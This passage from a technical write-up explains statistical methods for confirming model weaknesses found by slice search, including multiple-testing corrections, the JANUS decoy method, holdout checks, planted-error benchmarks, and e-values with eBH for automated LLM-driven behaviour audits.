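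*AutoSlicer* (Liu, Rosen and Suganthan, 2022) adapted this kind of search to run on many computers at once. It estimates a p-value for each slice from 20 random resamplings of the data and reports slices below 0.01, without correcting for the number of slices tested. In one electricity dataset, it examined 30,000 slices and reported 317. Even if no slice were weak, as many as 300 would fall below a 1% threshold by chance. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because the 317 exclude slices contained in other significant ones and slices where the model did better than average. Still, a user can't tell from such a list how many of the weaknesses are real.

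### One threshold for attributes that overlap

Attributes often occur together, and Bonferroni is needlessly strict when they do. The max-T permutation rule takes the overlap into account. A program shuffles the errors among the photographs, leaves all the attribute labels as they are, and computes the lift for all 40 attributes. It records the largest lift in either direction, *M*, and repeats this thousands of times. For each real attribute,

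adjusted p-value = (1 + number of shuffles with *M* ≥ |lift|) / (1 + number of shuffles)

Because the labels stay in place, night photographs that show headlight glare still show it after every shuffle. If the 40 attributes were all copies of one attribute, their lifts would be identical in every shuffle, and the rule would be no stricter than a single test at 5%, whereas the Bonferroni correction would still divide the 5% threshold by 40. The two methods give similar results when the attributes are unrelated.

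The rule limits the family-wise error rate when no attribute matters. Repantis and colleagues point out that when some attributes do matter, the guarantee requires further conditions, for example that the real effects don't change how the unrelated attributes behave under chance.

When slices differ greatly in size, each lift should be divided by its standard error before taking the maximum. A slice of ten road-sign photographs has a standard error of about ten points, about three times that of a slice of 100. Without the division, small slices would produce most of the largest lifts and raise the threshold for the other slices.

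### JANUS and its decoys

JANUS, which Repantis and colleagues published in June 2026, shuffles the attribute labels instead of the errors. In their controlled audit on the questions about linked tables, they tested ten attributes: five basic properties, such as a long chain, and five combinations of these. They split the questions at random into a discovery set and a holdout set of 80 each.

To make a decoy, JANUS picks one of the ten attributes and shuffles its yes/no labels among the discovery questions. The decoy applies to as many questions as the original but has no real connection to the errors, so its lift is a sample of what chance can produce. Repantis and colleagues made 200 decoys for this audit.

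JANUS then looks for a lift τ that many real attributes reach and few decoys do. If *L* is the number of real attributes, *K* the number of decoys, *R*(τ) the number of real attributes with a lift of at least τ in either direction, and *D*(τ) the same count for decoys, then

estimated false share = (*L*/*K*) × *D*(τ) / max(1, *R*(τ))

JANUS tries the size of each real lift as τ and picks the smallest that keeps the estimate at or below 10%. For example, if six of the ten attributes and 12 of the 200 decoys reach some value of τ, the estimate is (10/200) × (12/6) = 10%.

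Searching many attributes tends to select those whose lift is inflated by chance, so JANUS recomputes the lift of each selected attribute on the holdout set. It confirms an attribute if both groups contain enough examples, the lift has the same direction as before, and the gap meets the ten-point minimum. It confirmed six attributes.

| Attribute | Error rate with it | Error rate without it | Lift in discovery set | Lift in holdout set |
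|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long chain | 65.0% | 7.5% | 67 points | 48 points |
| Long chain, indirect question | 72.5% | 24.2% | 55 | 42 |
| Long chain, indirect question, distractor rows | 70.0% | 31.4% | 44 | 34 |
| Long chain, distractor rows | 62.5% | 27.5% | 27 | 42 |
| Long chain, flattened tables | 57.5% | 29.2% | 27 | 30 |
| Needed rows near the ends of the tables | 22.5% | 50.0% | −25 | −30 |

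Repantis and colleagues had built the long chains into the questions, so this tested whether JANUS could recover a known difficulty. When they repeated the analysis with 200 different random splits, JANUS confirmed the long chain in all 200 and the three-part combination in 132.

They also applied JANUS to two public benchmarks, with 100 decoys each. On MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 84 of 150 correctly. On LongBench v2, a test of reading long documents, it answered 56 of 115 correctly. JANUS confirmed none of the seven attributes on MuSiQue and none of the 41 on LongBench. In the same LongBench answers, SliceLine, a search program from 2021, found groups with error rates of up to 93%, which could easily have been mistaken for discoveries.

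### Decoys against standard tests

The formula behind JANUS is closely related to Benjamini–Hochberg. When at least one attribute passes, requiring the estimate to be at most *q* is the same as requiring

*D*(τ)/*K* ≤ *q* × *R*(τ)/*L*

This is the Benjamini–Hochberg condition, with the share of decoys that pass in place of the p-value. For yes-or-no attributes, however, an analyst can calculate the p-value exactly, by the same kind of counting as in Fisher's test, while decoys only estimate it.

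Repantis and colleagues ran the standard methods on the same attributes with the same holdout check. Benjamini–Hochberg with a 10% limit confirmed the same six attributes as JANUS. With a 5% limit it confirmed two, and max-T confirmed three. No method confirmed any attributes on either benchmark.

An uncorrected 5% test confirmed only four of the ten attributes, while Benjamini–Hochberg with a 10% limit confirmed six. This is possible because the Benjamini–Hochberg threshold for the sixth of ten attributes is 0.10 × 6/10, or 0.06. Two of the six must therefore have had p-values between 0.05 and 0.06 in the discovery set, and they passed because the other four had such low p-values.

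To measure false alarms, Repantis and colleagues shuffled the errors 50,000 times within each half of the data, so any pattern found afterward had to be false. The table gives the chance of at least one false finding, with a 10% limit for both methods.

| Audit | Benjamini–Hochberg, before holdout | Benjamini–Hochberg, confirmed | JANUS, before holdout | JANUS, confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | 5.4% | 1.4% | 11.0% | 3.3% |
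| MuSiQue | 6.6% | 1.6% | 9.9% | 2.6% |
| LongBench v2 | 4.6% | 1.4% | 23.0% | 8.5% |

JANUS did worst on LongBench because it had only 100 decoys for 41 attributes. With so few, an attribute can pass alone only if its lift exceeds every decoy's. If all 141 lifts were independent draws from the same distribution, the largest would belong to a real attribute in 41 out of 141 audits, or 29%. The simulated rate was slightly lower, perhaps because the attributes overlap.

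Using more decoys reduces the problem. In a second simulation of the LongBench audit, the chance of a false finding before the holdout check fell from 40.4% with 41 decoys to 22.6% with 100 and 9.8% with 1,000. The chance of a confirmed false finding fell from 16.8% to 8.4% and then 3.7%, still more than twice the rate for Benjamini–Hochberg.

JANUS also applies one lift threshold to slices of every size. The LongBench audit allowed attributes with only three examples in the discovery set. The lift for such an attribute has a standard error of about 30 points, compared with 13 or 14 for an attribute that splits the data evenly. Decoys of the small slices therefore make the threshold too high for the evenly split attributes. Exact p-values avoid this problem because they account for each slice's size.

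Repantis and colleagues acknowledge that decoys had no advantage over standard permutation tests in these experiments. Decoys are easy to explain to people who don't know statistics, but an analyst with a fixed list of yes-or-no attributes should use exact p-values with Benjamini–Hochberg, or max-T if even one false finding would be a serious problem.

The results on the public benchmarks provide little evidence about whether the model has weaknesses there. Repantis and colleagues simulated audits of the same sizes in which one attribute really raised the error rate from 40%.

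| Audit size | 5-point gap | 10-point gap | 15-point gap | Gap confirmed about 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | 0.9% | 3.3% | 8.7% | 36 to 37 points |
| MuSiQue | 1.0% | 3.7% | 9.7% | 36 to 37 points |
| LongBench v2 | 0.4% | 1.5% | 3.8% | 46 to 47 points |

JANUS confirmed gaps of 5 to 15 points less than 10% of the time. An ordinary test of one attribute chosen in advance, using all 150 MuSiQue questions, would detect a 15-point gap about 45% of the time. JANUS's rate is lower because it tests several attributes, splits the data and requires a ten-point gap in the holdout set. When the dataset is this small, an analyst with good reason to suspect one attribute should test only that one.

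### Five findings, one pattern

Correcting for multiple testing limits false findings but doesn't remove attributes that duplicate each other. Five of the six attributes that JANUS confirmed involve a long chain, and Repantis and colleagues interpret them as one pattern. The earlier comparison covered only long-chain questions, with and without distractor rows. Their published rates also cover the other combinations of chain length and distractor rows.

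| Extra attribute | Error rate on long-chain questions with it | Error rate on other long-chain questions |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect question | 72.5% | 57.5% |
| Indirect question and distractor rows | 70.0% | 63.3% |
| Distractor rows | 62.5% | 67.5% |
| Flattened tables | 57.5% | 72.5% |

Among long-chain questions, the model made fewer errors on flattened tables, even though JANUS confirmed "long chain with flattened tables" as a weakness with a lift of 28 points. The lift is high only because the comparison group contains many short-chain questions, which the model nearly always gets right. Indirect questions may make long chains harder, but with 40 questions in each group, even a 15-point difference has a p-value of about 0.16. The audit therefore supports two patterns, one for long chains and one for the position of the needed rows.

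The same duplication appears in Slice Finder's results. Its top five slices in the census data include married people (14,065), husbands (12,463) and wives (1,406). The husband and wife slices together cover nearly the same people as the married slice. *Divisi* (2025), an interactive tool for exploring subgroups, draws a map of how slices overlap, which makes duplicates easier to spot.

DivExplorer, a program from 2021, removes some duplicates automatically. In *Looking for Trouble*, Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis define a slice's divergence as its error rate minus that of the whole dataset. DivExplorer drops a slice if removing one of its attributes changes the divergence by less than a chosen amount. The paper demonstrates this on COMPAS, software that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS wrongly rated 8.8% as high-risk. The rate was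 30.8% for African American men aged 25 to 45 with more than three prior offences, a divergence of 22.0 points. Without "male", the divergence is still 21.1 points, so a cutoff of one point would remove the slice that specifies "male" and keep the broader one. *Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts* (2024) uses a similar rule but compares *t*-values instead of raw differences, which accounts for how precisely each difference is measured.

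DivExplorer also divides a slice's divergence among its attributes, using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its players. It adds the attributes one at a time, records how much each changes the divergence, and averages over every possible order. For an attribute *a* in a slice *I*,

contribution of *a* = Σ [ |*J*|! (|*I*| − |*J*| − 1)! / |*I*|! ] × [ Δ(*J* with *a*) − Δ(*J*) ]

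The sum covers every subset *J* of the slice's other attributes, including the empty one, and |*J*| is the number of attributes in *J*. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the attributes in *J* come before *a*.

In the road-sign data, night has a divergence of 9 points. Suppose blurred photographs have a divergence of 14 points and blurred night photographs have 19. Night adds 9 points if it comes first and 5 if it comes after blur, an average of 7. Blur adds 14 points if it comes first and 10 if it comes after night, an average of 12. The two averages add up to the full 19 points. In the COMPAS slice, prior offences contributed the most, followed by race, and sex contributed very little.

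Pastor and colleagues extend this to an average over all sufficiently large slices, which can reveal attributes that matter only in combination. They created 50,000 artificial examples with ten yes-or-no attributes and added errors only where the first three had the same value. None of the three stood out when tested alone, and some irrelevant attributes had larger divergences by chance. The averaged contributions identified all three. Testing 40 attributes one at a time can miss this kind of weakness, even if the analyst corrects the p-values properly.

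The contributions describe how the errors are distributed, and they can't separate attributes that always occur together. Pastor and colleagues note that two such attributes each receive half the credit. If the blurred photographs were exactly the ones taken at night, DivExplorer would divide the excess errors equally between darkness and blur, even if blur caused all of them.

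## Checking a pattern found by search on new examples

A correction for multiple testing limits how many false patterns an audit reports, but it doesn't correct the size of the reported lifts. These are too large on average because a search tends to pick attributes whose lifts are high by luck, a bias known as the winner's curse.

Suppose the road-sign classifier gets 10% of all photographs wrong, and its developers test 40 attributes that are unrelated to the errors and each appear in 100 of the 1,000 photographs. Each lift has a standard error of about 3.2 points. The largest of the 40 lifts will average about 7 points, which means 16 or 17 errors in that slice instead of 10. The slice's expected lift on new photographs is zero. With 400 unrelated attributes, the largest lift would average about 10 points, as much as the lift for night. If each of the 40 attributes appeared in only 25 photographs,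 the largest lift would average about 15 points.

Selecting patterns for significance also exaggerates real effects. If night truly raised the error rate from 10% to 15%, the result would be significant about 36% of the time, and the measured increase in those cases would average nearly nine percentage points instead of the true five.

The same bias affects summaries of how unevenly a model performs, as Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) show in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*. If a model is 80% accurate for each of 100 groups of 50 people, the best and worst groups will typically appear about 28 points apart. Lum and colleagues suggest estimating the variance between groups instead, because it has a simple correction:

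true variance ≈ observed variance − average squared standard error of the groups

Bootstrapping, which resamples the data to estimate uncertainty, adds the sampling noise a second time, so it needs a second correction. In 1,000 simulations where all groups had equal accuracy, none of the 95% intervals contained the true variance without the second correction, while more than 99% did with it. Lum and colleagues also tested a model that predicts income from census data. The share of high earners it identified seemed to vary between age groups and between racial groups before the corrections, but afterwards the data were compatible with no variation.

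### When the search uses the errors

The inflation is greater when a program uses the errors to decide which examples belong in a slice. The "night" slice includes every night photograph, but a clustering program can leave out the ones the model classified correctly. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that is 90% accurate on pictures of zebras with people. A program that returns only the misclassified 10% would make the accuracy look like 0%, and "zebras with people" would still describe every picture in the slice.

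Their algorithm, PlaneSpot, carries this risk. It places images on a two-dimensional map according to how the classifier represents them internally, adds the classifier's confidence as a third coordinate, and groups nearby images. CB-SLICE clusters only misclassified images, so every slice has a 100% error rate. In its tests, however, the model correctly classifies about 80% of the images in one known weak group, land birds pictured over water, as Konforti and colleagues note.

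Statisticians have developed valid tests for groups found by clustering, mostly for a different problem. Gao, Bien and Witten (2020), in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, generated 2,000 datasets with no real groups, divided each into three clusters, and tested whether two of the clusters had different averages. The ordinary test gave far too many small p-values because the clustering had already separated high values from low ones. Splitting the data didn't help, because assigning the points in the second half to the clusters found in the first half separates high values from low ones again.

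One solution is to compare the observed difference only with differences that would have produced the same clusters. In one example, the centres of two clusters are 4 units apart, and the program would have found the same clusters at any distance above 2.8. The p-value is the probability of a distance of at least 4, given that it is at least 2.8. The method assumes normally distributed data. *Selective inference for k-means clustering* (2022) extends it to another common clustering program. *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering* (2023) extends it to tests of one named feature at a time.

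These methods test the same features that formed the clusters, whereas error analysis tests a separate outcome. If a program groups photographs by appearance alone, an ordinary test of the groups' error rates is valid once it is corrected for the number of groups. The ordinary test is invalid if the program also uses the errors or the classifier's confidence to form the groups, and the methods from Gao and colleagues don't cover this case.

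Splitting the data works here as long as the classifier's errors don't affect which new photographs are assigned to the slice. Domino groups images partly by their correct and predicted labels, so using it to assign the new photographs would group errors together again. A written description of the slice avoids this because a person can apply it without knowing whether the classifier was right.

### What people conclude from a slice

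Finding a real weakness in a model is of little use if people describe it wrongly. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues tested how often people form a correct hypothesis when they look at a slice, in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023). They trained an image model to detect objects in COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs, and chose five kinds of object: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. They counted a photograph as an error if the model missed the object in it.

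For each kind of object, Domino and PlaneSpot each produced four slices. As a baseline, the researchers made four more by picking misclassified images at random. Fifteen computer science students with some machine learning experience each saw 12 of the 60 slices without knowing which method had produced them, and three students saw each slice. For each slice, they looked at 20 images with the errors marked, described one group on which they thought the model did badly, and selected the images that matched their description. This produced 180 hypotheses.

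To check a hypothesis, the researchers used CLIP to rank photographs of the same kind of object by similarity to the description. They went through the top 80 and kept up to 40 that matched, without knowing which method had produced the slice or which images the model had got wrong. They then compared the model's accuracy on these images with its accuracy on the 100 images closest to a plain description such as "a photo of broccoli". A hypothesis counted as correct if accuracy was at least 20 points lower on the matching images.

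At least 15 matching images were found for 136 of the 180 hypotheses, and 70 of those 136 (51%) were correct. The share that were correct was 73% for Domino, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random errors. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant (p < 0.001), and that p-value probably overstates the evidence because the test treats three descriptions of the same slice as independent.

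People who looked at an arbitrary set of failures still named a real weakness 35% of the time, so a few correct guesses are weak evidence that a discovery tool works.

A slice that was easy to describe was no more likely to lead to a correct hypothesis. For Domino and PlaneSpot, people matched an average of about 13 of the 20 images to their description, compared with 9 for random errors. But the number of matching images was almost uncorrelated with whether the hypothesis was correct (correlation 0.06). When at least 15 images matched, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses from the two algorithms. Johnson and colleagues think the algorithms pick out a group's failures even when the model does well on the group as a whole, as in the zebra example.

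People also disagreed about what the slices showed. All three people gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the 40 slices from Domino and PlaneSpot, and all three differed for 30%. They agreed, for example, that one slice showed broccoli on pizza. A team that shows each slice to only one person can easily mistake that person's interpretation for the pattern the algorithm found.

### How firm the 51% is

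The 20-point threshold is arbitrary, but the ranking is the same at every threshold up to 50 points, with Domino first and random errors last. The result for a single hypothesis is much less certain. With only 15 matching images, a group with a true gap of ten points would pass the 20-point threshold about one time in five.

Image retrieval is a bigger problem because CLIP ranks clear, typical views higher. The model detected broccoli in 88% of the images closest to "a photo of broccoli" but in only 58% of all broccoli images. The researchers therefore compared one retrieved sample with another. They also tried comparing the matching images with all images of that kind of object, and using a different ranking that favoured images that fitted the full description better than the plain one.

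| Method of checking | Random errors | PlaneSpot | Domino | All testable hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with a retrieved sample | 35% | 49% | 73% | 51% |
| Compared with all images of the object | 20% | 41% | 53% | 37% |
| Different ranking, compared with all images | 48% | 67% | 89% | 68% |

The study gives good evidence that Domino helps people more than random failures do, but the share of correct hypotheses could be anywhere from about a third to two thirds. In a smaller comparison of five descriptions, the model was 47% accurate on matching images from the original ranking and 30% accurate on those from the alternative. All these images matched the descriptions, so the choice of ranking alone changed the measured accuracy by 17 points, nearly the whole threshold.

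The retrieved images also came from the photographs that the algorithms had searched, so a sample could include some of the failures that had suggested the hypothesis. This would make the hypothesis look more accurate than it is. A stricter check would label a random sample of photographs that the algorithms had never processed, instead of the top-ranked ones.

### Tests with planted errors

Another way to evaluate a discovery algorithm is to run it on a model built to have known weaknesses. SpotCheck, from Plumb and colleagues, does this with artificial images of squares, rectangles, circles and text, which vary in features such as size, colour and texture. A classifier predicts whether each image contains a square. To create a weakness, SpotCheck chooses a combination of features, such as a large blue square with a striped circle, and gives every training image with that combination the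 wrong label. The test images keep their correct labels.

The researchers generated 100 such classifiers, each with one to three planted weaknesses. The classifiers were about 99% accurate on images outside the weaknesses and almost always wrong on images inside them. Each algorithm could return up to ten slices. A slice matched a weakness if at least 80% of the slice's images came from that weakness. An algorithm had found a weakness if its matching slices together covered at least 80% of that weakness.

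The discovery rate is the share of planted weaknesses that an algorithm finds. Here, the false discovery rate is the share of returned slices that match no planted weakness. The researchers calculated the false discovery rate only for classifiers on which the algorithm found something.

| Algorithm | Discovery rate | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 3% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% |
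| Spotlight | 79% | 9% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% |

All four algorithms did worse when a classifier had more weaknesses, often because they merged two weaknesses into one slice. This matters because earlier benchmarks mostly planted only one weakness per classifier.

*Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, 2023) introduces InfEmbed, a later method that groups test examples whose errors trace back to similar training examples. On a version of SpotCheck with fewer features, InfEmbed found 91% of the weaknesses and PlaneSpot found 85%. The reported uncertainty in InfEmbed's rate is nine percentage points, so the difference could easily be chance. A larger share of InfEmbed's groups were false (15%, compared with 7% for PlaneSpot).

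False discovery rates are probably much higher on ordinary data. SpotCheck's classifiers make almost no errors outside the planted weaknesses, so an algorithm has few other errors to group into a false pattern. The planted weaknesses are also extreme. An algorithm that finds a group with an error rate near 100% may miss one where the rate rises from 10% to 20%.

Planted weaknesses were much harder to find in models trained on real photographs. Plumb and colleagues planted weaknesses in models trained on COCO and lowered both 80% requirements to 50%, but PlaneSpot's discovery rate was still only 48%, and Domino's was 38%. They couldn't calculate a false discovery rate, because a slice that matched no planted weakness might have matched a natural one.

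The ranking also depends on the benchmark. PlaneSpot ranked first of four methods on SpotCheck, but *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* usually ranked it last of four on 886 problems from the collection used to test Domino. The paper's own method usually came first, followed by Domino and Spotlight. Newer methods still rely on such tests. In 2026, Konforti and colleagues scored CB-SLICE on known weaknesses but judged its new discoveries only by inspecting examples. A high score on planted errors is a reason to try an algorithm, but each pattern it finds on a new dataset still needs its own check.

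### How to confirm a pattern

The check starts with splitting the data by source into a discovery set and a holdout set before anyone searches for patterns. All photographs from one drive belong in the same set, as do all scans from one patient. Otherwise, a dirty windscreen on a single night drive could cause errors in both sets and make a problem with that drive look like a general weakness at night.

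The analyst can search the discovery set freely, with any number of attributes or algorithms. The analyst should also look there for counter-evidence, meaning examples that fit the description but that the model got right. Johnson and colleagues note that most tools retrieve examples similar to those that suggested the hypothesis, which can reinforce a mistaken belief. If the suspected weakness is "signs in snow", the analyst should look at photographs of signs in snow that the classifier read correctly. They may show that the classifier fails only when snow covers part of the sign.

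The analyst then freezes the description, the comparison group, the expected direction and the smallest gap that would count. The description has to be specific enough to decide borderline cases. For the hypothesis "people feeding a giraffe", Johnson and colleagues required a person in the picture and food in either the person's hand or the giraffe's mouth. They didn't count pictures where a person stood near a giraffe but there was no food.

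Next, someone who can't see the model's answers should find all the matching examples in the holdout set, or a random sample of them. Hand-picked counterexamples can help revise a description, but they would bias an estimate as much as hand-picked failures do.

Finally, the analyst calculates the lift from the holdout set alone, because combining it with the search set would bring back part of the inflation. If several patterns reach this stage, the analyst corrects for the number of patterns tested, regardless of how many attributes the search tried. The analyst can also require a minimum gap, such as the ten points in JANUS.

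Splitting the data reduces power. Putting half of the road-sign photographs in each set leaves 50 night photographs in the holdout set and raises the standard error of the lift from 4.1 to 5.8 points. A true ten-point lift would be significant only about two times in three, even with a one-sided test. A pattern that fails the check may still be real, especially if its holdout lift is positive but uncertain.

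### Using the holdout set only once

If the developers adjust the description after a failed check and try again, a harmless description may eventually pass by chance. With ten harmless descriptions, each tested at the 5% level, the chance that at least one passes can reach about 40%. Looking at the holdout errors to improve the description is worse, because the holdout set then becomes a second discovery set. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) cites machine learning competitions on the website Kaggle as evidence of the problem with reusing a holdout set. Competitors repeatedly submit models and see their scores on the same test set, and those scores are often noticeably better than their scores on a test set used only once.

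Some methods allow limited reuse of the holdout examples. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) presents an algorithm that controls how much an analyst learns from each check. The analyst sees only the discovery result if it is close to the holdout result, and otherwise sees the holdout result with random noise added. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) restricts the output further, to a yes or no for each hypothesis.

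Limiting the output helps because it limits how the developers can adapt. Suppose they plan three checks and learn only whether each one passes. They have one possible first hypothesis, at most two possible second ones (one after a pass, one after a failure), and at most four possible third ones. With at most seven possible hypotheses in total, a threshold of 0.05/7 for every check keeps the chance of any false confirmation below 5%, however they choose their next hypothesis. With ten checks the total is 1,023, and the threshold becomes impractically strict. Collecting new photographs is usually better then.

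### When the slice is too rare to split

If the dataset contains only 12 photographs of signs in snow, splitting them would leave six in each set, enough to detect only a very large gap. It is best to use all 12 for discovery and collect new ones for the check. The developers could search unlabelled dashcam footage for snow, or record new footage in snowy weather, and label every suitable sign they find. They should decide how many to collect before seeing the classifier's predictions.

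If new data are unavailable, an analyst with a fixed list of attributes can adjust the interval instead. Bonferroni intervals cover the true lift of every attribute at once, so they also cover the lift of whichever attribute looks worst. They can be wider than necessary when one attribute's estimated lift is far above the rest. The zoom correction in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) focuses on attributes that could plausibly have ranked first. As the gap between the top attribute and the others grows, its interval shrinks towards the unadjusted interval.

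The zoom correction wouldn't help much with the road signs. A competing attribute drops out of the calculation only if it trails by about three times the half-width of the interval. The half-width here is 13 points, so an attribute would have to trail by nearly 40, about four times the lift for night. The interval would stay close to the Bonferroni one, from −3 to 23 points. The method also needs a list of candidates, so it can't correct an estimate for a cluster that a program formed from the errors.

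Cross-fitting uses every example for both searching and testing, but never in the same round. The analyst divides the data into, say, five parts, finds the worst slice in four of them, measures its lift in the fifth, and repeats this until each part has served as the test. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a study of randomised experiments, found that cross-fitting reduces bias best when the candidates are nearly equal, which is common among suspected causes of error. However, the worst slice may be "snow" in one round and "glare" in another. The average lift then measures how well the search works, so it can't confirm that snow is a weakness.

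Medical researchers face a similar difficulty when they search trial data for patients who respond differently to a treatment. *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (2026) presents a correction that removes most of the winner's curse but leaves an error that can be about as large as the standard error. Its interval is for the effect in the subgroup the search selected, which may differ from the effect in the true subgroup. Likewise, an interval for the 12 photographs in a cluster called "snow" applies to signs in snow only if the cluster is a fair sample of them. If it isn't, or if nobody can check, the developers should record snow as a possible cause and test it on new photographs taken in winter.

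## Testing hypotheses while an automated search is running

A language model can now search for another model's weaknesses with little human help. It proposes a hypothesis, for example that a chatbot writes longer recipes in French than in English, and sends the chatbot some queries. After reading the answers, it either gathers more evidence or proposes a new hypothesis. Because it can collect new answers after stating each hypothesis, every batch can act as a holdout set. But nobody knows in advance how many hypotheses it will test or how many answers it will collect for each, and both numbers depend on the results so far.

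### Why a search can't stop when p falls below 0.05

Suppose the road-sign classifier gets 10% of photographs wrong whether or not the sign is wet, and a search tests whether it does worse on wet signs. The search collects photographs in equal batches. After each batch, it recalculates the p-value from all the photographs so far, and it reports a weakness as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05. The chance of a false alarm is 5% with one batch, but rises to about 14% with up to five batches, 19% with up to ten, and 37% with up to a hundred.

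The p-value rises and falls as data arrive, and the search can report a finding the first time the p-value drops below 0.05. Ramdas and Wang (2024) note in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* that a search with no limit on its data will typically reach a false finding eventually. Collecting a little more data when a result is "almost significant" is a milder version of the same mistake.

### Evidence as a bet

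An e-value is a measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It is like the money held by a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against the null hypothesis at odds that would be fair if it were true. If the null hypothesis is true, no betting strategy makes money on average, so ending up with a large sum is evidence that it is false.

Suppose the null hypothesis is that the classifier gets 10% of night photographs wrong, and the gambler bets that the rate is 20%. Each wrong answer multiplies the gambler's money by 0.20/0.10, or 2, and each right answer multiplies it by 0.80/0.90, or 0.89. If the true rate is 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.89, which is 1. The 20 errors and 80 correct answers in the night photographs turn the $1 into

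2²⁰ × (8/9)⁸⁰ ≈ $85

The gambler can stop at any time. If the null hypothesis is true, the probability that the money ever reaches *c* dollars is at most 1/*c*. This result is called Ville's inequality, and *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) applies it to systems that produce predictions continuously. A search that tests one hypothesis and stops when the e-value reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, no matter how often the e-value is checked.

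This freedom reduces power somewhat. If the developers look only once, after 100 photographs, the e-value needs 19 errors to reach 20, while an ordinary one-sided test against the same 10% rate needs 16 to reject. Patra and Jha point out that the loss of power also depends on how well the bet matches the true effect. A gambler who had bet on a 50% error rate would have lost almost everything on the same night photographs.

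### Turning p-values into e-values

A search that already calculates a p-value for each batch can convert it with

*e* = κ × *p*^(κ − 1)

where κ is a number between 0 and 1 that the analyst chooses beforehand. With κ = 0.5, this is 0.5/√*p*. A p-value of 0.01 gives an e-value of 5, a p-value of 0.25 gives 1, and a p-value of 0.5 gives 0.71. Smaller values of κ are riskier bets. With κ = 0.2, a p-value of 0.01 gives 8, but a p-value of 0.5 gives only 0.35.

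E-values from successive batches can be multiplied if each batch contains new data. Three batches with p-values of 0.01 have e-values of 5 each, which multiply to 125. Multiplying p-values doesn't work. Five batches with p-values of 0.5 contain no evidence of a weakness, but their product is 0.03. The corresponding e-values multiply to 0.18, which correctly counts slightly against the hypothesis.

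*The Anytime-Valid Logrank Test* (2020), which develops e-values for medical trials, shows that researchers can also multiply e-values from separate trials of the same null hypothesis. The product remains valid even if the researchers stopped because they ran out of money, as long as the decision to stop depended only on past data.

Converting a p-value to an e-value loses some evidence. The 20 night errors have a one-sided p-value of about 0.002 against a known rate of 10%, and this converts to an e-value of 11. The direct bet on a 20% error rate gave an e-value of 85.

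### Selecting findings with eBH

The eBH procedure is the version of Benjamini–Hochberg for e-values. With *K* hypotheses and a permitted false discovery rate of *q*, it finds the largest *k* for which

*k*th largest e-value ≥ *K* / (*k* × *q*)

and reports the hypotheses with the *k* largest e-values. With ten hypotheses and a 10% target, a lone finding needs an e-value of 100. Two findings need at least 50 each, and four need at least 25 each. The hypothesis with three batches at p = 0.01 passes alone with its 125. After two batches it would have had 25, enough only if at least three other hypotheses had 25 or more.

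This guarantee holds however the e-values are related, which is useful because a language model often proposes overlapping hypotheses.

Another option is LORD, a relative of alpha-investing that makes a final decision after each test and raises its significance threshold after recent discoveries. In *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, Sargsyan (2025) simulated an automated research system that tests 2,000 hypotheses. The false discovery rate was 41% with a fixed 5% threshold and about 1% with LORD and a 5% target. LORD suits a search that tests each hypothesis once, while e-values also let a search return to a promising hypothesis with new data.

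### What uncorrected searches report

*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) applies these ideas to searches run by language models. The paper distinguishes failure cases from failure patterns. A failure case is a single input that a model gets wrong, such as one drawing of a snowflake that it fails to complete. A failure pattern is a claim about a kind of input, such as that the model fails on more than 10% of snowflake drawings.

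Two of the five tasks involved text: finding dishes for which a model writes a longer recipe in French than in English, and finding contested topics on which it answers without words such as "may" or "possibly". The other three involved image generators: finding prompts that produce too many orange cats, prompts that produce too many right-handed people, and patterns that a model can or can't mirror across a vertical line.

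Five existing methods searched these tasks for patterns without running a statistical test. Self-report prompts the target model to describe its own behaviour. Uniform probing spreads queries over fixed categories, and repeated-sample probing collects several answers to each query. Adaptive red teaming chooses new queries based on earlier answers. The investigator agent also keeps a log of everything it has seen.

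The researchers tested each reported pattern on 100 new queries. P-values for false patterns should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about half should be above 0.5. The researchers' main estimate of the share of false patterns is therefore twice the share of all patterns with p-values above 0.5. This estimate can be too high when some patterns are the opposite of the truth, because nearly all of those patterns have p-values above 0.5.

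Madras and colleagues reported false discovery rates of 0.4 to 0.95 for the uncorrected methods. They then added eBH as a wrapper. The search uses half its queries to propose hypotheses and the other half, which are new, to test them. A program converts each p-value to an e-value and applies eBH with a target false discovery rate of 10%.

| Search method | Text tasks, uncorrected | Text tasks, with eBH | Image tasks, uncorrected | Image tasks, with eBH |
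|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 93% | 1% | 67% | 19% |
| Uniform probing | 70% | 2% | 67% | 7% |
| Repeated-sample probing | 63% | 2% | 59% | 10% |
| Adaptive red teaming | 45% | 0% | 51% | 10% |
| Investigator agent | 27% | 2% | 53% | 10% |

The wrapper removed most false findings. The 19% for self-report on images is above the target, possibly because some hypotheses were too vague for both tests to measure the same thing.

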